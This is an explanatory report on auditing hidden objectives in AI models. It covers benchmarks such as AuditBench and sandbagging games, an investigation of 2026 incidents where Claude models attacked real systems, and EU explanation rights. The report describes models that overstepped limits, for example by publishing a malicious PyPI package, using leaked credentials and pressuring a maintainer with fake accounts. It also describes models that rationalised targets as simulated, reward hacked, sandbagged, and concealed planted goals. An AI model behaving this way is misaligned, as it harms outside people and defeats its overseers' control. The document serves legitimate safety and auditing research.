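Testing on one planted objective gives little evidence about which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. One model, for example, gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. All of the models were also trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, which is a more lenient test than asking for a single explanation.

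The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as a chat reply. Tools for reading or changing internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents about their behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered average success by almost 4 percentage points.

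Some failures came from how the agent used its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked generic questions about coding and never tested for that kind of cheating. Better agents may learn more from the same evidence.

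AuditBench tests what a model tends to do, whereas the shop's manager wants to know which facts led to a refusal. In *Pando*, which comes closer to her question, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models had learned to explain the true rule, some to give a false explanation based on other information, and some to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

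When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for reading their internals. When they didn't, attribution based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the less successful tools mostly picked up the presence and content of each piece of information, whether or not the rule used it.

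### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

A common objection to all these tests is that training a model on narrow examples leaves obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models trained this way with their versions from before that training. It averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens of random web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference pointed to words like "culinary", even though the text was unrelated to baking. Agents given this information were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces.

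The planting method also affects how easily a habit can be found, even when the resulting behaviour is equally strong. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to plant habits such as recommending Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. How easily four interpretability tools could find the habit still varied widely. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how an unintended habit would arise. This supports the objection, although the models had only about a billion parameters and the differences between methods were not consistent.

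The training used to plant an objective can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used in *Pando* had damaged the models' ability to hold ordinary conversations. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method and tested the logit lens, a tool that converts activations from a middle layer directly into scores for tokens. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so some of the failures in *Pando* may have come from damage to the models rather than from the tools.

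Zhong and colleagues defend tests on planted models by arguing that tools that do poorly in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to succeed at auditing real models. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, provided that the planting hasn't damaged the models, but not to expect the same success rates on real models. The method that worked best in the original game is especially doubtful for real models, because an objective that arises in ordinary training may not be spelled out in any set of documents. However, some real faults do have an identifiable source, such as the mismatched translations behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

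### What an outside auditor needs

Chat access may be enough to find behaviour that appears in ordinary replies. In AuditBench, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by chatting. Chat access may also be enough if a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing, but someone has to read the results carefully. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall results exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours. The clearest evidence against the other two saboteurs was in individual transcripts but missing from the overall summary.

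Concealment makes the task much harder, and access to internals doesn't necessarily solve it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still slightly worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

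These results suggest that an outside auditor looking for a hidden objective should ask for more than chat access. The auditor needs to be able to search the training data from every stage, including pretraining. Reading activations, editing them and training copies of the model require its weights, or a developer willing to run these experiments for the auditor. Minder and colleagues' comparison also requires a version of the model from before the suspect training. Other material can matter too, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the context given to automated auditors, which in some tests included a codebase, can affect their results.

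An auditor could use a test account to find out whether the refund agent refuses frequent claimants more often. The auditor would need to search the developer's training data to find out whether the agent learned this from documents that treat repeat refunds as a sign of fraud. Even if the auditor found such documents, they would still have to intervene on the model to show that what it learned from them caused this customer's refusal.

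## Why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, and how the explanation changed

Researchers could check the answers in the auditing games because they had planted the objectives themselves. When Claude models attacked real companies and people during security exercises in 2026, investigators had no known answer to check their explanations against. They have looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, a model that went into use in June of that year. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, first explained that the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

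### What happened, and the first explanation

The exercises, built by an outside partner, were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret text called the flag. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

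Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably scanners that security companies run to check new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a real company's live database. An internal research model of similar ability broke into a stranger's system after its assigned target had shut down. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's.

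In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise's simulation. Its evidence was that Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its reasoning text. Others repeated the explanation as fact. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote in August that Claude "mistakenly believed" it was operating within its guardrails.

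By 31 August, Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning" but had not settled how much the models knew (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

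The July search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

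### Reading the reasoning text

Anthropic relied mainly on reading what each model did and wrote. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It later described the security companies' scanners as part of a realistic simulation, but it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

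The researchers tested whether the model could have read the evidence differently. They showed fresh copies of the model one tool result at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each result pointed to a real or a simulated system. They did the same for the internal research model, using only tool results from the period when it was debating that question.

| Judgement | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
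|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy read the result as real | 79% | 66% |
| Original reasoning text read it as real | 1% | 31% |
| Original text read it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original text was ambiguous or took no position | 27% | 31% |

The 1% stands for three results, so the comparison seems to cover about 270 results and not all of the run's 1,881 actions.

The gap does not prove bias by itself. The original run began with a statement that there was no internet access, which the fresh copies never saw, and someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. If $E$ is a new piece of evidence, the odds should change as follows:

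$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{real})}{P(E\mid\text{simulated})}$$

Suppose the instructions justify starting odds of 1 to 99 that the internet is real, and each tool result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one result, the odds are only 2 to 99, so it is still reasonable to call the environment simulated. After seven independent results, they are 128 to 99, and the internet is more likely real than simulated. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven results, though they were not independent, because one very good simulation could explain many of them. Even so, a careful reasoner would at least have remarked often that the evidence pointed to a real internet, and Mythos 5 clearly did so only three times.

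The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the fresh copies had to weigh each result, whereas the model may have called a result simulated in the original text only because it had already reached that conclusion.

This method is limited because models don't always write down what influences them, as Anthropic acknowledges and the hint experiments also showed. The reasoning text can also persuade its reader. One of Anthropic's monitors, which searches stored transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning text and left the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. A human investigator who starts with the reasoning text could make the same mistake.

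### Questions in the middle of a run

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a person and let the model reply. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

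The rate then jumped to about 40% at a compaction, when a summary of earlier work replaces a transcript that has grown too long. The outside world had not changed, so the jump probably came from what the summary kept or left out. The answers therefore depended at least partly on the text the model was given.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic thinks the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. The model may instead have taken the promise of privacy as a hint that it had something to confess. Asking the same private question during a harmless run would help distinguish these two explanations.

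When the model did admit some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. At action 81, for example, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers challenged it, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

Anthropic concludes that because such answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes the model has a stable belief to report. If it composes each answer from whatever its context contains, it may not have one, and its answers could conflict without the model hiding anything. The company acknowledges that the wording of a question changes the reply, so "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" can get different answers.

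### Changing the evidence and rerunning

In resampling, researchers edit the evidence and rerun the model from a chosen point, so they don't have to rely on the model's account of itself. Another language model grades whether each rerun contains the action in question, and the researchers compare how often the action occurs with and without the edits. If a rerun lasts several turns, a Claude model writes the tool results.

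Anthropic reran Mythos 5 for five turns from action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. In some reruns the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, and in others signs that it was fake. When they added signs of reality at action 67, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

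At the end of the reruns, the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 10% of unedited reruns, 17% of those with signs of reality and 3% of those with signs of a simulation. The ranges for the first two figures overlap, so the evidence that signs of reality increased talk of harm is weaker than the evidence that they increased talk of reality.

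When a blunter edit to the tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Reminders of the exercise's scope also worked, especially when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it is already on it, and observed the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the internal model. But instructions may also have less effect the further back they are, whatever comes in between. Inserting a few turns of unrelated work after the reminder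 would show whether the model's own attack caused the decline.

The method also has limits. The invented tool results don't perfectly match real ones. Each rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful acts, and the model may simply continue them. The grading models can also make mistakes, though an error matters less to the comparison between conditions if it affects all of them equally.

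Anthropic trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a weak reason, since the July explanation came from trusting the reasoning text. Experience may help researchers notice when a text is odd, but they cannot use it to determine whether the text gives the real cause of the model's behavior.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

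Anthropic used two tools to look for a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations contained. One of them, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word in a large collection of text. Words of doubt that the model had not written, such as "probably" and "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

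The researchers also translated activations into English with natural language autoencoders. For 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning text described the environment as simulated, a translation suggested it was real. The nearby text contained neither the word "real" nor any doubt about the simulation, so the translator could not have copied the idea from there. But "real" is ambiguous. One translation mentioned that "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which might mean only that the payment page worked.

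The researchers also searched for rationalisation in answers where the model had called its actions harmless. They counted an answer if at least three of five translations showed signs of it at ten or more tokens. About 4% of answers (103 of 2,430) met this standard. One translation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers point out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the translation may just describe that text.

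They consider the results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive alongside the others. That seems right, because these translators often produce false details, and in earlier tests they rarely showed whether one thing in an activation caused another.

### Opus 4.7 and the internal research model

The simulation explanation never fitted Opus 4.7. In its reasoning text, it called the company's website real and counted 433 "real app users". When the researchers questioned it during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that its own actions were authorised. It usually assumed that the exercise's organisers had an arrangement with the company, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

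Anthropic tested this by adding either evidence that the company was real or evidence that the attack was unauthorised.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Left the site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 77% |
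| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model's assumption that it had permission was probably a real cause of the attack, because evidence about permission changed its behavior a lot, while evidence about whether the systems were real made no difference. The assumption was still reckless, and the model questioned it in only 1.5% of reruns.

The answers to follow-up questions are less convincing here. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. But the researchers also asked what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant, which made the question close to a leading one.

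The internal research model examined more carefully whether its environment was real. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and decided it was in a sealed replica. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. It later attacked a neighbouring system, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

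From that transcript alone, an investigator might conclude that the model stopped because it realised the company was real. In the reruns, which started from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when a fictitious name replaced the real one. The real name therefore mattered, but it was usually not enough to make the model back off.

The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always backed off when they wrote that the environment was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral opening. So reasoning text can determine what this model does next, at least when someone else has written it.

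It is hard to say how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If every block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be $1 - 0.945^{10}$, or about 43%, and within 500 actions about 94%. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, the attack could have lasted much longer. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

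The model was also willing to give up. When the researchers added an instruction explaining how to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but an error in the surrounding software prevented it. It never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning text, and it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

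### Looking for a cause in training

If Mythos 5 had learned to reason this way, it might be possible to find where in its training that happened. Anthropic built twelve simulated scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning, ran each model through them five times, and had another model score the bias from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least biased. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 1.7 for the newer Opus 5 and 1.6 for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier on its tests, but most older models scored worse on this one, with averages of 4.5 to 5.9. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape from a restricted environment in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Mythos 5 stands out much more in the simulated security exercises.

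The researchers then searched the reinforcement learning records for milder cases, in which a model recognises a constraint and argues its way around it. They found these in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The most common argument was that the tests would not check for a violation. If training had been rewarding such arguments, the rate should have risen. However, the researchers could count only biased reasoning that appeared in the text, and nobody knows how closely these mild cases relate to the attack.

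In one pattern that looked more like the incident, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". In some of these tasks, the intended solution was unavailable. The websites were in fact simulated, so training could have taught the model that it is usually safe to assume a simulation. But this behaviour also became rarer as training went on.

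Anthropic found a decision that probably made things worse, but not a root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. The company released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy from the middle of training, with an average bias score of 5.2, and trained it further with a wider set of such tasks. Its score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment supports the idea that more of this training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from.

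### The UK institute's own incident

Mythos 5 also attacked people during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. This time its internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who was not involved in the exercise, to accept the code. The attempt failed. UK AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

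The institute was more cautious than Anthropic from the start. Its August paper, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes, said it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. Two months later, the institute published its full inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as Anthropic's parallel assessment.

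A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI also had the complete reasoning text of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's, but lacked detailed information about how the companies had trained the models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams shared and discussed their findings throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked without contact.

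Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's own summary of its work, taken just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced the summary's word for the people, "personas", with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the account was older than the exercise and that an attack would have consequences for real people. For each number of clarifications, they let the model continue 25 times with simulated tool results. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer.

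With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

In Anthropic's reruns, by contrast, one plain statement was enough to stop the original plan. This may be because Anthropic put the statement in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary whose listed next steps were still part of the attack. That explanation would fit the finding that scope reminders lost their effect after a few turns.

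The gap between what the model answered and what it did may also be less strange than it looks, because a model may answer a question about harm correctly but never raise the issue unprompted. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57% of runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The gap also depended on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, a clear gap remained only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

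The institute's main evidence for "motivated reasoning" is a list of 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes the attack was the intended solution. All the arguments favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

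That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the researchers compiled the list from answers about a person they knew to be real, so they could easily have overlooked bad arguments that the person was real. A better test would include cases where the target is simulated, to see whether the model makes equally bad arguments for stopping.

The other result, which is harder to dismiss, is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on. Opus 5, which judged the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, found net evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one. Anthropic had observed the same change in its own incident. In both cases, the model's stated view moved away from the evidence while it carried out the plan.

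### Bias, honest error or idle words

The simplest alternative to "biased reasoning" is that Mythos 5 made a sincere mistake. Anthropic's instructions were false, and the model had trained largely in simulated environments, so it had reasons to expect another one. It also usually stopped when told plainly that the host was real. But a sincerely mistaken model should become less confident as contrary evidence comes in. Instead, Mythos 5 became more confident. AISI's exercise also included no false statement about internet access that could explain the model's behavior.

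A biased conclusion can still be sincere, since people who talk themselves into a convenient belief may really hold it. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and "biased" refers to how the model reached its conclusion, whether or not it was honest. The word "motivated", which Järviniemi and colleagues still use, goes a little further because it implies a motive. They think the most likely motive is finishing the task, but acknowledge that this is difficult to analyse.

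A more sceptical reading is that the talk of simulation had no effect and Mythos 5 would have attacked without it. The resampling at action 67 supports this reading, because the text changed a great deal while the behaviour hardly changed. AISI's reruns support it too. In Anthropic's later simulations of the exercise, every harmful run contained a claim that the surroundings or the people were fake. That fits either reading, since the claim could have made the model willing to attack or simply accompanied the attack.

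The strongest evidence against this reading comes from the internal research model, whose behaviour switched completely when researchers wrote its conclusion for it. Anthropic does not report doing the same with Mythos 5. Instead, it put the decisive statement in a tool result, and the model may have stopped the attack because it treated that statement as new evidence or as an implied order. Researchers could test directly whether the conclusion mattered by rewriting the reasoning at action 82 to conclude "this is the real PyPI" and leaving everything else unchanged. The change at action 67 does not answer this question, because the text there changed only to "might be real", and a reckless model could accept that risk.

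The four incidents also suggest that recklessness explains more than bias does. Mythos 5 and the internal model wrote that the internet was simulated, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but permitted, and the early Opus 4.6 wrote that the machines belonged to the exercise. In each case, the model could not complete its task in the intended way, or had not yet managed to, and continued by using an open connection. Four models in one partner's environment are too few to establish a common cause. For Mythos 5, "biased reasoning" describes the text well, but the experiments have not yet shown that the bias caused the attack.

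### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic and AISI built larger simulated tests based on the incidents, and Mythos 5 did worst in both. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system, while AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's test |
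|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different things, and Anthropic's automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the range from 0.3% to 33% for Mythos 5.1 shows how little a single rate reveals about real use. Across the tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked much less often than Mythos 5.

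XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. In September, Anthropic favoured training, and its experiment with extra tasks gives that explanation some support. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out awareness. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (its willingness to act as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often.

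A model that suspects its targets are simulated may be willing to attack them, while one that suspects researchers are testing its conduct has a reason to behave well. Anthropic's training experiment does not rule out this second effect, because it also measured behaviour in simulations, and the extra tasks may have made the model better at recognising such tests. Researchers could check by steering the newer models' activations away from the idea of a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with earlier models, and seeing whether the attacks return.

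In replays of the real transcripts from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. In replays from the point where the internal model began attacking its neighbours, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. These replays lasted one turn and began with another model's actions, so they are a poor guide to what the newer models would do from the start.

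### METR's inquiry

An independent inquiry could help settle some of this. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. The agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of 5 December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

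Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

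Outsiders can check part of the explanation because Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI. They can read the reasoning text and judge whether the model dismissed good evidence. They would need the model itself to repeat the resampling, and they would need access that only Anthropic can grant to check the activation results or the search of the training records.

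## What European law lets a person ask about an automated decision

METR could investigate the Claude incidents only because Anthropic agreed to give it access. People in the European Union who want to know the reasons for an automated refusal depend less on a company's goodwill, because they can go to court for an explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract.

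### A phone contract and a secret score

A phone company turned down a woman identified as CK in court papers because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating business, had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent also showed her to have very good credit, which seems inconsistent with the refusal.

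An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her more information. The company gave her nothing further, and the dispute over enforcing that ruling reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The complexity of a calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

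An applicant who knows only that the factors in her score have "equal weight" cannot tell which one made her fail. In an invented example, three factors are each marked from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is an average of 50. An applicant who gets 70 for her age, 60 for her time at her current address and 5 for her postcode averages 45, and fails because of her low postcode mark.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive much more, including the data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores that the same formula had produced over a twelve-month period, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require all this. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is an intelligible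 explanation. By the same reasoning, a bank could not satisfy a customer's request by sending her every activation in its language model.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two more years at your address, you would have passed". The court left the Vienna judges to decide whether that would be enough in her case.

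The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy them. But the Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them, and the ruling only partly deals with this. CK can check whether Dun & Bradstreet's data about her are correct, and the company has to explain any difference between the good result it reported to her and the bad one it gave the phone company. But she has no general right to the material she would need to test the explanation herself.

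Regulators and courts can see more than the person affected by the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that the law cannot make this a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An expert might therefore be allowed to examine the whole formula even if the customer receives only a summary.

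This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing to refund a kettle may not be significant enough. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, that stops companies from avoiding the GDPR by splitting the work between them. Producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. CK could therefore pursue the business that scored her, even though it was the phone company that refused her.

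### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts further duties on the companies that build and use "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own lending agent is both.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without containing the documents that the agent read.

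Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Legal disputes can last much longer than six months. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence long before the CJEU ruled.

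Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to read its logs. If the system has features that help explain its output, the instructions must describe them. Article 13 does not give the customer a right to any of this.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be aware that they may trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational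 chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what triggers a review and what the reviewer may decide.

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text, lets someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the decision, as long as it was based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects. It can therefore cover a loan officer's final decision made with an agent's advice, when the GDPR's right may not apply.

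The right also has exceptions, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice.

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

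| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits directly | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Deployer and authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 13, information | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, oversight | Provider | Deployer's staff | 2 December 2027 |
| 19, keeping logs | Provider | Authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 26, keeping logs and assigning overseers | Deployer | Authorities and affected people | 2 December 2027 |
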